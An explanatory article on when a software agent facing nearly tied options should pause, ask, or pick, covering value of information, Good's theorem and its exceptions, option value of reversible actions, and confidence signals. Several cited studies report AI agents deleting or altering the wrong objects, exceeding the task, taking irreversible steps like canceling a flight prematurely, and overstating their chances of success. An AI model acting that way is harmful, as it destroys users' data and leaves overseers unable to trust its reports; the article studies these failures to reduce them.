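# When an agent's best options are nearly tied: whether to pause and gather information

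## What a near-tie is and what an agent can do about it

In decision theory and computer science, an agent is anything that selects actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a robot or a program that runs on a language model. A near-tie arises when two or more of an agent's possible actions look almost equally good. Philosophers have argued about such cases since antiquity. Near-ties now matter in practice for software agents that edit files, book travel and maintain servers, because users often give instructions that could mean more than one thing.

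Suppose a user tells an agent with access to their disk to "delete the old backup", and the agent finds two folders that fit the description, `backup_2023` and `backup_old`. Deleting either folder is a candidate action, meaning an action the agent is considering and could carry out now. The agent does not know which folder the user means. Its belief is the set of probabilities it gives to the possibilities, say 52% for `backup_2023` and 48% for `backup_old`.

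Suppose that deleting the right folder scores 100 and deleting the wrong one scores 0. Leaving both in place scores 20, since the job remains undone but the user loses nothing. The expected value of an action is the average of its possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Deleting `backup_2023` has an expected value of 0.52 × 100 + 0.48 × 0 = 52, and deleting `backup_old` has an expected value of 48. The gap is the difference in expected value between the best and second-best actions, which here is 4 points. A near-tie is a choice in which the gap is small compared with the values at stake, as 4 points is compared with 100.

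The agent's next action depends on its policy, the programmed or learned mapping from its observations to its actions. A policy that always takes the action with the highest expected value deletes `backup_2023`. If the probabilities are accurate, that policy deletes the wrong folder in about 48 of every 100 such cases.

Real agents do much the same. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,208 prompts for server-maintenance chores such as deleting stale branches, many of them with phrases like "the old one" that matched several objects. They tested five combinations of model and agent software. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which an agent acted, it touched the wrong object, did more than the task required, or both. The prompts were deliberately vague, so these figures don't estimate how often such mistakes happen in practice. More worryingly, the agents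 were barely less ready to act when the wording placed the same operation on a shared production system, where a mistake spreads and nobody can undo it.

### Three situations that look alike

The same small gap between options can have different causes. The agent may know that the options are equally good, it may lack a fact that would separate them, or the options may serve values that can't be compared on a single scale.

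The easy case is when the agent knows its options are equal. If the two folders are identical copies and the user wants to keep just one, deleting either scores 100 and there is nothing to find out. The stock example in philosophy is a shopper taking one of two identical soup cans. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this "picking" in a 1977 essay. As Sunstein quotes them in *Picking vs. Choosing*, they used "choosing" only where differences in a person's preferences determine what the person takes. The equality doesn't have to be perfect. Someone could tell the shopper the weight of each can to any number of decimal places, but Champagne (2015) argues in *Don't Be an Ass* that the relevant situation arrives when the weights match exactly or when she stops caring, whichever comes first.

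The agent doesn't know whether to delete `backup_2023` or `backup_old`. The expected values are 52 and 48, but one deletion is actually worth 100 and the other nothing. The user knows which is which, so a one-line question would raise the expected score from 52 to 100, minus a deduction for the interruption. The value of information is this improvement from choosing after learning something instead of before, leaving out the deduction.

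The case of clashing values is the strangest and most disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's example of a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they do not seem equal either, because if they were, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and it does not appear to be. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, makes the same argument with dessert. Someone finds neither lemon sorbet nor apple pie tastier. Whipped cream improves the pie, but she still finds neither tastier. If the two had been equally tasty, the improved pie would now be tastier than the sorbet. Chang picked dessert because ignorance is unlikely to explain the taster's judgment, since she is the authority on what tastes good to her right now.

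Not everybody accepts that such options exist. Some philosophers hold that one option is better, or that the two are equal, and that we cannot tell which. Others blame vagueness in the word "better", and Chang argues for a fourth relation, "on a par", beside better, worse and equal. Champagne thinks it doesn't matter whether the choice is between two soup cans or between a soup can and a banana, since "utility" is abstract enough to cover both, so long as one wants each option equally. That is fair if one does want them equally, but the whipped cream example casts doubt on whether one does.

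Adding a small bonus to one option, like the whipped cream, also gives an agent a rough test of which situation it is in. A coupon on one of the soup cans gives the shopper a reason to take that can and no reason to look further. Adding cream to the pie changes nothing. With the folders, a bonus can change which one the agent would guess but barely change the value of asking. Suppose `backup_old` is the larger folder, and the space it frees adds 10 points to deleting it, whether or not it is the right one. Deleting it now has an expected value of 58, against 52 for the other folder, so the two options are less closely tied and the agent would guess `backup_old`. But asking the user would still raise the expected score by almost 47 points, compared with 48 before the bonus.

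When an agent acts for someone else, a clash of values is partly a problem of ignorance. Suppose a user asks it to free some disk space, and the only large folders hold family videos and recordings of the user's band. The agent should not decide which matters more. The two may be incomparable for the user, but the user's decision is a fact that the agent can try to find out. Asking may not settle the matter, because the user may not have an answer ready.

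These cases are hard to tell apart by watching behaviour, since a person who takes the pie may have been indifferent or may have been unable to decide and taken something anyway. Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, describes distinguishing indifference from indecisiveness as a challenging task. His laboratory experiment let people select several items from a menu instead of only one, and included both forced and free choices. A software agent's log is ambiguous in the same way, because a quick deletion looks the same whether the agent knew the folders were copies or guessed.

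### Buridan's ass and Fredkin's paradox

The best-known example of a tie is a hungry donkey exactly midway between two identical piles of hay. It has no reason to prefer either pile, so it stays where it is and starves. The story is named after Jean Buridan, a 14th-century French philosopher, although no such donkey appears in his writings. Aristotle had already mentioned a man, as hungry as he is thirsty, who stands between food and drink and cannot move. He used the example to ridicule a theory that the Earth stays in place because the forces on it balance. The Persian philosopher al-Ghazali imagined a man before two equally tempting dates and concluded that, since the man will surely take one, people must have a power to distinguish between like things. Buridan himself held that the will, faced with two courses it judges equal, can only suspend judgement until circumstances change, and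 later writers invented the donkey to mock him.

Buridan was in effect recommending a pause, which is sound advice whenever waiting brings new information. The donkey will learn nothing by waiting. Its policy is to walk to the better pile, which doesn't cover the case where the piles are equally good, and adding a rule such as "if they are equal, go left" would save its life. Hesitating also does harm, because the donkey gets hungrier while it deliberates. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport later turned the story into a theorem about decisions under a time limit. In *Buridan's Principle*, he describes how he is sometimes unable for a fraction of a second to decide whether to stop at a light that has just turned yellow, and he suspects that such moments cause serious accidents.

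In the section *Fashion and Style* of *The Society of Mind*, Marvin Minsky described a milder version of the predicament, which he credited to his associate Edward Fredkin and named Fredkin's paradox. The more equally attractive two options seem, the harder it can be to choose between them, even though the choice matters correspondingly less. An agent that thinks until it has a clear winner will therefore put most of its effort into the choices that matter least. Minsky suggested making arbitrary choices the way one made them before, but quitting reasoning "only when we're fairly sure that further thought will just waste time".

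A near-tie can seem like a reason to pause, because the agent is unsure which option is best and should find out more before it does something it may regret. It can also seem like a reason to just pick, since the agent loses little by taking either option if they are about equally good. The case of the backup folders shows how these two intuitions can lead to different choices.

Fredkin's paradox is about options that seem equally attractive, and options can seem that way even when one is much better. On the agent's present belief, deleting `backup_old` instead of `backup_2023` lowers expected value by only 4 points, so in that sense the choice hardly matters. But the 4 points are an average over two possibilities, and in each of them the right deletion is 100 points better than the wrong one. With identical copies, the options are equally good in every possibility, and the paradox holds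 in full. So "pick" is good advice when the options are close in every state the agent thinks possible, and "pause" is good advice when they are close only on average and the agent can learn which state it is in.

Pausing can be worthwhile even when the options are not nearly tied. If the agent were 90% sure of `backup_2023`, the expected values would be 90 and 10. Asking a question would still raise the expected score by 10 points, which may well justify a one-line message.

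### The responses open to the agent

An agent in a near-tie can pick at once, think longer, observe, ask, abstain, or take a reversible step. Thinking, observing and asking are all forms of pausing, since each delays committing to any candidate action.

An agent that thinks longer can use only the information it already has. It might reread the conversation and notice that the user complained about `backup_2023` an hour ago, but more thought will not produce a deciding fact that is missing from its records. To get new information, the agent can check when each folder last changed, or whether a scheduled job still writes to one of them. It has to check before taking any action that could cause damage. In *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents canceled a flight and only then discovered that there was no suitable seat to rebook, which left the user without a flight.

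An agent can ask the person who knows which option is right. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, distinguishes two easily confused kinds of question, requests for a missing fact ("Which of the two final_report.pdf files do you mean?") and requests for permission ("May I permanently delete this file?"). The agent with two backups needs a fact. If it asks "May I delete the old backup?", the user will say yes, and the agent still won't know which one the user means. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) recommends naming the candidates and what distinguishes them in the question, especially before deletions and other risky actions. If the agent only has to read something, it can often return both candidates without asking.

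Abstaining means declining to choose, which ends the task or leaves it to someone else. Liu and colleagues use the word more broadly, for refusing, asking for clarification or otherwise withholding a critical action. The narrower sense is more useful for near-ties, because asking a question normally leads to a choice and abstaining does not. In the example, leaving both folders alone scores 20, which is worse than a guess. If the wrong deletion had destroyed the user's only copy of ten years' work, leaving both alone could easily have scored best.

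The remaining response is to make a wrong guess less harmful. In Pochampally's scenarios an agent can move a file to the trash, where the user has 30 days to restore it, or delete it permanently. If the agent moves `backup_2023` to the trash and a wrong guess takes only minutes to undo, that guess might score 90 instead of 0. The expected values rise to 95.2 and 94.8, and even a perfect answer from the user could add no more than 4.8 points, so picking is reasonable. If the user wanted disk space, however, the trash usually frees none until somebody empties it.

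Many systems offer no way to undo an agent's actions. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of the reports that showed whether recovery was possible, 40% involved harm that nobody could fully repair. The true share is probably lower, because people are more likely to report disasters than near misses. The researchers proposed a filesystem that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user commits them, so nearly every change to a file can be reversed. It can't reverse effects outside the files, such as a leaked password.

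The right response depends on numbers that the agent has to estimate, which suggests an order for the work. First, the agent or its designer calculates the potential benefit and downside of pausing. Next, the agent detects the near-tie using a trigger, the rule for when to pause. A trigger based on closeness alone would make the agent pause even over trivial choices, such as between two similar cans of soup. This would lead to over-asking, which means pausing or asking when the answer would not improve the outcome enough to justify it. The agent then decides what to find out and gathers that information until a stopping rule ends the pause. It then chooses, sometimes with the options still tied. Finally, the designer tests whether the agent paused at the right times.

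## Calculating whether a pause is worth its cost

A pause is worthwhile when the expected improvement in the choice is worth more than what the agent gives up by pausing. To put a number on that improvement, the operations researcher Ronald Howard imagined a clairvoyant who could resolve a decision maker's uncertainty for a fee. In *Information Value Theory* (1966), he treated the value of information as the most that the decision maker would give up for the answer. According to *On the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff and Identifying Epistemic Actions in POMDPs*, Howard saw a defect in Claude Shannon's information theory, because two processes can be equally random but have very different economic consequences. For example, an agent might be equally unsure which of two different folders the user wants to delete and which of two identical folders the user created first, but only the answer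 about deletion is worth anything to it.

The essay applies Howard's measure to POMDPs, a standard mathematical model of agents that act step by step without seeing the full state of their surroundings. In one simulated maze, the agent starts midway between two spots, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a penalty of 10. A signpost some distance from both shows which is which. When the calculation left out what the agent would learn, the two best first moves had the same value. When it included learning, walking to the signpost had the highest value. So an agent can break some ties by counting what it would learn from each action.

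### The value of knowing the difference

Let D be the value of option A minus the value of option B. The agent doesn't know D, but it has an estimate, m, and a standard deviation, s, which measures how far D is likely to be from m. Assume that D follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). The size of m is the estimated gap between the two options, and a larger s means the agent has more left to learn about D.

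Suppose m is positive, so the agent would take A. If it learns that D is positive, it takes A anyway and has gained nothing. If it learns that D is −15, it switches to B and gains 15. The value of information is the average of these gains, counting all the zeros:

V = s·φ(m/s) − |m|·Φ(−|m|/s)

Here φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from that curve falls below x. We can derive the formula by writing D as m + s·z, where z is a draw from the standard curve. D is negative when z is below −m/s. Averaging the gain, −m − s·z, over that region gives −m·Φ(−m/s) from the constant part and s·φ(m/s) from the varying part. The formula uses |m| so that it also holds when B is the favourite.

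Φ(−|m|/s) is the probability that the agent's current favourite is actually the worse option. The ranking reverses only if D falls from m to below zero, and the first m points of that fall only cancel the favourite's lead. The term s·φ(m/s) is the average size of the fall, counted as zero whenever the ranking doesn't reverse. The term |m|·Φ(−|m|/s) is the average part of the fall that cancels the lead. With m = 10 and s = 10, the two terms are 2.42 and 1.59, and subtracting the second from the first gives a value of 0.83.

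By the same reasoning, the user's answer in the backup folders case was worth 48 points, which is the 48% chance of switching times the gain of 100 points.

The formula predates Howard's concept of the clairvoyant. In *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, Bickel (2008) credits the formula to a 1959 work by Schlaifer. Some values follow.

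| Gap, m | Uncertainty, s | Chance that the favourite is worse | Value of learning D exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50% | 3.99 |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.40 |
| 10 | 10 | 16% | 0.83 |
| 20 | 10 | 2% | 0.08 |
| 10 | 40 | 40% | 11.45 |

With s fixed at 10, the value is highest at the exact tie and falls quickly as the gap between the options widens, so the intuition that a near-tie calls for a pause is partly right. Delquié (2008), in *The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference*, showed that under quite general conditions, well beyond the bell curve, a source of information is worth most to someone who is indifferent between the options, and less as the preference for one of them grows.

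However, s usually differs from one choice to the next. The exact tie with s = 1 resembles a choice between two brands of soup that the shopper knows well. The last row of the table might represent a choice between a familiar supplier and an untried one that could be far better or far worse. The familiar supplier leads by 10 points, yet finding out about the untried one is worth nearly 29 times as much as settling the tie over soup, and almost three times as much as settling the tie with s = 10. An agent that looks only at the gap would sign with the familiar supplier without investigating the other.

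### Noisy information

Few sources reveal D exactly, as a clairvoyant would. Suppose the agent can observe D plus an error with standard deviation σ. It should then move its estimate only part of the way from m towards the observation, by the fraction s²/(s² + σ²). If s and σ are both 10, it moves halfway. The observation will typically differ from m by √(s² + σ²), so the new estimate will typically differ from m by that amount times the fraction, which is s²/√(s² + σ²). An observation helps only by moving the agent's estimate, so replacing s in the formula with the size of this typical move gives the value of the noisy observation.

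With s = 10 and σ = 10, the replacement for s is 7.07, and at an exact tie the observation is worth 2.82 instead of 3.99 without noise. Noise reduces the value proportionally more when one option leads. With a gap of 10, the same noise cuts the value from 0.83 to 0.25, because a noisy observation seldom moves the estimate enough to change the choice. Repeating the observation reduces the noise, but each repeat adds to the cost.

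Bickel considers an oil company deciding whether to drill a well. The company's estimate of the well's value has a mean of $10 million and a standard deviation of $20 million, and not drilling earns nothing. A seismic survey costs $2 million, and its results have a correlation of 0.5 with the well's true value. Perfect information would be worth $3.96 million. One tempting argument is that the company should buy the survey because its price is well below the value of perfect information. Another is that a correlation of 0.5 makes the survey half as good as perfect information, and therefore worth about its price. In Bickel's experience, practitioners and students find the second argument compelling.

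Both arguments are wrong. Bickel's version of the formula multiplies s by the correlation, the same adjustment as for σ. The survey is therefore worth as much as perfect information about a well with a standard deviation of $10 million, as in the third row of the table. By Bickel's figures that is about $0.84 million, less than half the survey's price. The survey's value also rises faster than its correlation. If the correlation were 25% higher, at 0.625, the survey would be worth about 80% more. The half-as-good argument would have been right only if drilling and not drilling were exactly tied.

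Bickel also considers a company that dislikes risk. To that company, the well is worth only as much as a sure $8 million. This brings drilling closer to a tie with not drilling, and the survey's value rises to $1.26 million, which is still not enough to justify buying it.

De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, explain why weak clues matter so much more near a tie. They prove that information has no value if one of the currently best options will remain a best option whatever the agent learns, and some value otherwise. One of their examples has two possible states of the world and three actions. A cautious action yields 2 in both states, a second yields 3 in state one and 0 in state two, and a third yields 0 in state one and 2.5 in state two.

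Suppose an agent gives state two a probability of 80%. The cautious action and the third action then tie at 2. A clue that is equally likely to move the probability up or down by five percentage points is worth 0.06. If the agent instead starts at 50%, the same clue is worth nothing, because the cautious action remains best anywhere between 33% and 80%.

With perfect information, the order reverses. Learning the true state is worth 0.60 at the tie and 0.75 at 50%, where one option clearly leads. This is consistent with Delquié's result, which restricts how the probabilities may differ between the cases compared. Here, changing the probability of state two changes both the gap between the options and the amount left to learn. An agent should therefore care a lot about how close the options are if it can get only weak evidence, but more about the stakes if it can ask for the answer.

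The bell-curve formula also makes the value of information look simpler than it is. In the formula, a larger s always raises the value, but Bickel cites a proof by Gould that greater uncertainty doesn't always make information more valuable. Bickel also cites work by Samson and colleagues showing that two facts together can be worth more than the sum of their separate values. For example, neither the month nor the year in which the user made a backup might be enough to identify the folder, but the two together could be. An agent that evaluates its questions one at a time may reject both.

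### Subtracting the costs

The agent should pause if the value of the information is greater than the cost of gathering it plus the cost of the delay. Suppose asking a question costs 2 points in total, including the user's time and the wait. If s is 10, the question is worth asking only when the gap is below about 5 points. If s is 40, it is worth asking when the gap is as large as about 50. A fixed rule such as "ask whenever the options are within 5 points" would therefore be about right when s is 10, but would skip many worthwhile questions when s is 40.

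Some drawbacks of delay, such as the user's wait, are a fixed deduction from the value of asking. Others change the options themselves. Suppose the agent is choosing between two equally attractive hotel rooms, with s = 10, and there is a 25% chance that somebody books one of them before the answer arrives. If that happens, the agent takes the remaining room, which is no worse on average than the room it would have picked, but the answer no longer helps. The value of asking therefore falls by a quarter, from 3.99 to 2.99. If one room had been the clear favourite and somebody booked it, the agent would also lose the difference in expected value between the two rooms.

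Language-model agents have to estimate m and s, and an agent that underestimates s will undervalue new information. If the gap m is 10 and s is 40, an agent that believes s is 10 will value the answer at 0.83 instead of 11.45.

### Good's theorem

If the information is free, the calculation should never favor going without it. The statistician I. J. Good proved a version of this in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). As Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had posed about betting on a horse. A bettor can work out the horse's chances from the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, or from that fact and many others. On the view of probability that Ayer was criticising, each answer is correct relative to its own evidence, so Ayer asked why the bettor should prefer the one based on more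 evidence.

Good's theorem concerns an agent that maximises expected value, can observe something at no cost and will use what it learns rationally. For such an agent, observing before choosing has an expected value at least as high as choosing straight away. The expected value is strictly higher unless some single action would be best whatever the agent observed.

The backup folders illustrate the proof. Suppose the agent can read a log without losing any points. The log is equally likely to raise the probability that `backup_2023` is the right folder to delete to 80% or lower it to 24%, which averages to the original 52%. If the agent deletes `backup_2023` regardless, its expected score is 80 in the first case and 24 in the second, or 52 overall. If it reads the log and deletes whichever folder is then more likely to be right, its expected score is 80 or 76, or 78 overall. The agent could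 still ignore the log and expect 52, so reading it can't lower the expected score.

An agent that looks before choosing can pick the best action for each possible finding, while an agent that doesn't look must pick the same action whatever the finding would be. Let f(a, k) be the probability of finding k multiplied by the expected value of action a given that finding. Without looking, the agent's expected value is the largest sum of f(a, k) over all findings that any single action achieves. With looking, it is the sum of the largest f(a, k) for each finding, which can't be smaller. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to taxation. If each American state adopts whichever tax regime maximizes its residents' total income, the country's total income can't be lower than it would be under any single national regime.

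Others had reached much the same result before Good. Frank Ramsey proved a version in a two-page note that Brian Skyrms found in the Cambridge archives in 1986. Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician who had read Ramsey's work on probability, published a related argument about repeated bets in 1931. L. J. Savage included a proof in *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954.

Later work relaxed the requirement that the agent learn something for certain. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to observations that only make a proposition more or less probable, like a glimpse in poor light. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, extended it to agents that think without observing anything. Such an agent can also expect to gain, or at least not to lose, provided it trusts its thinking as a way of learning. For instance, it must expect that if the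 thinking leaves it 70% confident of something, 70% will be the right probability.

### Exceptions to the theorem

Nobody disputes that the proof is valid, so every exception is a case in which one of its assumptions fails. One assumption is that the information is free, which Ahmed and Salow take to exclude costs in money, time and opportunity. Most real pauses don't meet this condition.

Gathering information must also leave the options unchanged. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, but lights it to make sure it is dry and so uses it up before it is needed. A software agent makes the same mistake if it opens a single-use link to check whether the link works.

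In other cases, knowing the answer makes an outcome worse. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, adapts an example about someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She prefers the novel for its suspense and could first read, at no charge, a summary that names the villain. She is right to decline, because the summary would spoil the suspense. Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, would not count this summary as free, because he defines information as free only if neither getting it nor what it turns out to be changes how good any outcome is. This definition seems fair and leaves the theorem intact, but an agent has to check for such effects before applying the theorem.

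Cases with predictors are harder to dismiss. In another of Schwarz's examples, a psychologist has predicted which of two boxes a person would take if she had no evidence, and has put $1 in that box. If she chooses without evidence, she can expect to get the dollar. Someone offers her a note about which box holds the money, which she thinks is 90% likely to be right. If she reads it, she will follow it, and her expected winnings drop to 90 cents. In Good's proof, the value of choosing without evidence depends on the expected value of each box taken separately. If she has no idea which box she will take, each is worth only 50 cents by that measure, although she is sure to win the dollar by just choosing.

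The theorem also fails for agents that follow evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how good the world probably is, given that the agent takes it. Skyrms shows this with Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it expected the agent to take that box and leave behind a second box with a visible $1,000. An evidential agent would turn down a free look inside the closed box because it knows that it would take both boxes after looking, and that agents who take both usually find the closed box empty.

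Perhaps the most surprising exception does not involve a predictor. An unmarked clock has a single hand that points in one of four directions, numbered 1 to 4. From a distance, an observer can rule out only the direction opposite the true one. Ye, adapting a case from Ahmed and Salow, adds two bets, one on odd and one on even. Each wins 40 cents or loses 60 cents. Without looking, the observer finds both bets unattractive and declines them. If the hand is at 1, looking leaves 4, 1 and 2 as possibilities. Two of those are even, so she bets on even and loses. Wherever the hand points, looking makes her favour the wrong bet and lose 60 cents.

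She could infer the true direction from the three remaining possibilities only if she could tell exactly which ones her glance had ruled out. Ahmed and Salow doubt that people always can, though they don't claim to have settled the matter. They argue that Good's theorem, which was supposed to be obvious, depends on a disputed view of perception.

A dislike of risk can have the same effect. Ye gives an example using Lara Buchak's theory, in which an agent may give extra weight to bad outcomes. Three states have probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. One lottery pays 2, 1 and 0 in those states, and a riskier one pays −1, 4 and 0. With Ye's choice of weights, the agent rates the safer lottery at 0.28 and the riskier one at 0.14. If it first learns for free that the third state is false, it will prefer the riskier lottery. If it learns that the third state is true, both lotteries pay 0. The agent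 would rather not know, because finding out would lead it to choose as if it had accepted the riskier lottery, which it currently rates lower. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's theorem also fails for agents whose beliefs are too vague to state as single probabilities.

Some people think the failures count against the unorthodox theories, while others think the theorem should be weakened. Ahmed and Salow replace the theorem with the advice to make your action depend on the true answer to a question whenever you can do so freely. A glance at the unmarked clock doesn't let an agent do this, because the possibilities it leaves open for one direction of the hand overlap with those for the next. Ye objects that the advice is too weak, because an agent can follow it without learning anything, by making its action "depend" on how a two-headed coin would land.

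Ye's own solution is to require the agent to stick to the plan that looked best beforehand. More evidence gives the agent more plans to choose from, and it can still choose one that ignores the evidence, so an agent that keeps to its plan can't expect to lose by looking. The observer in the clock example could look and still refuse both bets. But keeping to a plan can mean acting against one's preferences at the time, and Ye notes that most writers on the value of evidence don't think rationality requires this. This is less of a problem for software, since a designer can fix the plan in advance.

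The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that the agent will use the information well. Skyrms points out that Good's proof requires the agent to be certain of this, and imagines a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusion from the evidence and then chooses the worst option. A more ordinary agent might misread the user's reply or trust an out-of-date log. If reading the log leads it to the right folder only 40% of the time, guessing would have been better, even if reading the log took no time or effort.

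### Irreversible actions

An agent has another reason to wait when nobody can undo the action. Suppose an agent is considering deleting a folder to free disk space. If nobody needs the folder, deleting it gains 20 points. There is a 10% chance that somebody does need it, in which case permanent deletion loses 170 points. The agent will find out tomorrow whether anyone needs the folder, and going a day without the space loses 2 points.

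Deleting now has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 170 = 1. Keeping the folder permanently is worth 0. These options are nearly tied, and an agent that compared only the two would delete. But the agent can also keep the folder today and decide tomorrow. It will then delete in the 90% of cases where the folder is unwanted and keep it otherwise, for an expected value of 0.9 × 20 − 2 = 16.

Now suppose the agent can restore the folder, and a mistaken deletion causes a net loss of only 5 points. Deleting now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 5 = 17.5 points, which is better than waiting.

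| | Delete now | Wait a day | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent deletion | 1 | 16 | 15 |
| Restorable deletion | 17.5 | 16 | −1.5 |

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to delete a folder today, and relevant information will arrive tomorrow. If the agent deletes the folder now, it can use that information to correct a mistake only if the deletion can be undone. Economists call the advantage of keeping a choice open "option value". Keeping the folder has this value because the agent can still delete it later, but a comparison of "delete" with "keep for good" leaves it out.

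Irreversibility alone doesn't make waiting worthwhile. If the agent would learn nothing by tomorrow, it would lose 2 points by waiting and face the same choice. Waiting can also have irreversible consequences. If the disk will fill up overnight and crash a server, the agent has to weigh the damage from the crash against the damage from deleting the wrong folder.

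## Detecting a near-tie and setting a threshold for pausing

The calculations above assume that the gap and the uncertainty are known, but a real agent has to estimate both. The signals available to it may include estimated values for its actions, the probabilities its model assigns to possible outputs, the confidence it states in words, and the amount of disagreement among several attempts. A trigger compares one of these signals with a threshold and makes the agent pause when the signal crosses the threshold.

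A signal discriminates if it tends to be lower before failures than before successes. It is calibrated if the confidence it reports matches how often the agent is right, so an agent reporting 70% confidence is right about 70% of the time. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate between rainy and dry days. Discrimination is enough for an agent that only has to hand its most doubtful tasks to a person, but an agent that weighs the risk of a mistake against the downsides of pausing also needs calibration.

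### Estimated action values

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It often keeps a Q-value, an estimate of total future reward, for each action in each situation. The difference between the two highest Q-values in a situation is a direct estimate of the gap between the top two actions.

The gap between the two highest estimated values doesn't show how uncertain those estimates are. If a learner starts with every Q-value at zero, all its choices are exact ties only because it hasn't learned anything yet. After long training, two corridors in a maze may still have equal Q-values because both lead to the exit equally fast. The gap is zero in both cases, although more information would help the untrained learner a lot and the trained one not at all. The expected values of the two backup folders likewise don't show how much the agent could gain by asking.

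### Output probabilities and false ties

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it gives a probability to every possible next token. An agent can therefore compare the probabilities of two commands with almost no extra computation. But these probabilities measure how likely the model is to write a command, not how likely the command is to be right. For example, a string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long description of a plan usually scores lower than a short description of the same plan.

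A model can also split its probability between several ways of writing the same thing. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of "computer" and "PC", which compete for probability even where they mean the same. Suppose a coding agent has to delete a folder and its model gives these probabilities:

| Command | Probability |
|---|---|
| `rm -r backup_old` | 35% |
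| `rm -r ./backup_old` | 33% |
| `rm -r backup_2023` | 32% |

The top two commands both delete `backup_old`, so the 2-percentage-point gap between them is not a near-tie between different actions. Together they have a probability of 68%, against 32% for deleting `backup_2023`. Splitting an action's probability across several commands can also put the wrong action on top. If the probabilities were 30%, 30% and 40%, the most likely single command would delete `backup_2023`, although the model put 60% on deleting `backup_old`.

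Holtzman and colleagues corrected for this by reweighting each answer according to how likely it already was in that kind of task, which improved the accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 models on multiple-choice questions. A simpler method is for the agent to add up the probabilities of commands that do the same thing before looking for a tie. It has to group them by effect, since "remove the folder" might mean moving it to the trash or deleting it permanently.

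*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that splitting cannot change the top choice if the total probability on strings outside the list of options is smaller than the difference between the top two options. If the options have 55% and 30%, and 15% lies on other strings, the first option stays on top because the runner-up can reach at most 45%. That is enough for a quiz, where only the top choice matters, but a trigger for pausing depends on the margin. The true margin here could be anything from 10 to 40 points, so an agent that pauses whenever it is below 20 still wouldn't know whether to pause.

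Even after grouping, the confidence margin, which is the difference between the probabilities of the top two options, doesn't measure the gap in expected value because it leaves out what the outcomes are worth. Suppose the model gives 52% to deleting `backup_2023` and 48% to deleting `backup_old`, a margin of 4 points. If the folders are identical copies, the gap is 0. With the scores used earlier, 100 for the right folder and 0 for the wrong one, the gap is 4. If wrongly deleting `backup_old` would instead score −1,000 because it destroys the user's only copy of ten years' work, deleting it has an expected value of 0.48 × 100 − 0.52 × 1,000 = −472, compared with 52 for deleting `backup_2023`, so the gap is 524.

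### Stated confidence

An agent can also report how confident it is. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this on 100 programming tasks with GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. For each task, a second agent running on the same model estimated the probability of success before the work began, during it, or after seeing the finished code.

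After seeing the code, the reviewing agents predicted success rates of 73% for GPT, 77% for Gemini and 61% for Claude. The actual rates were 35%, 22% and 27%. Gemini's estimates before starting averaged 99%, so it can have rated very few tasks as doubtful. Newer models have replaced all three, so the size of the error may have changed.

Inflated estimates would be easy to fix if they ranked the tasks correctly. A designer can record how often the agent succeeds at each stated level and replace that level with the observed success rate. This recalibration cut the average gap between GPT's estimates and the observed success rates from 42 percentage points to 1. But the estimates barely distinguished failures from successes. Their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure looks riskier than a randomly chosen success, was 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. After recalibration, such estimates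 are accurate on average but do little to help identify which tasks the agent is likely to fail.

A fall in confidence during the work doesn't seem to be a better trigger, because an agent that paused whenever its confidence fell would pause on almost every task. Claude's estimates dropped over the course of 97% of its tasks, and they dropped slightly more in successful attempts (46 percentage points on average) than in failed ones (38).

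Other results are a little more encouraging. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found stated confidence useful for ranking, though consistently too high to use as a probability without recalibration. The suggested explanation for this overconfidence is that an agent that has already committed to an action tends to justify it instead of criticising it. If so, it would be better to ask for the estimate before the agent commits. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, estimates made before starting discriminated slightly better than those made afterwards for all three models, but with only 100 tasks the differences could be chance.

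Telling the reviewer to look for bugs also helped. For one patch that added a missing search field, an ordinary reviewer estimated an 85% chance of success. A reviewer told to look for bugs found that a later function would still drop the field, and estimated 25%. The patch failed. For GPT, though, this instruction lowered confidence by about the same amount on good and bad patches, so recalibration could have achieved the same effect.

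Merely having tools available can also make agents overestimate their ability to solve a task, according to early evidence cited in *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026). Training agents against real outcomes can improve their confidence reports, but in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), the trained agent mainly got better at predicting which tasks it would fail, not which attempts at the same task would fail. That helps an agent decide whether to take on a task, but is much less useful for noticing that its current attempt has gone wrong.

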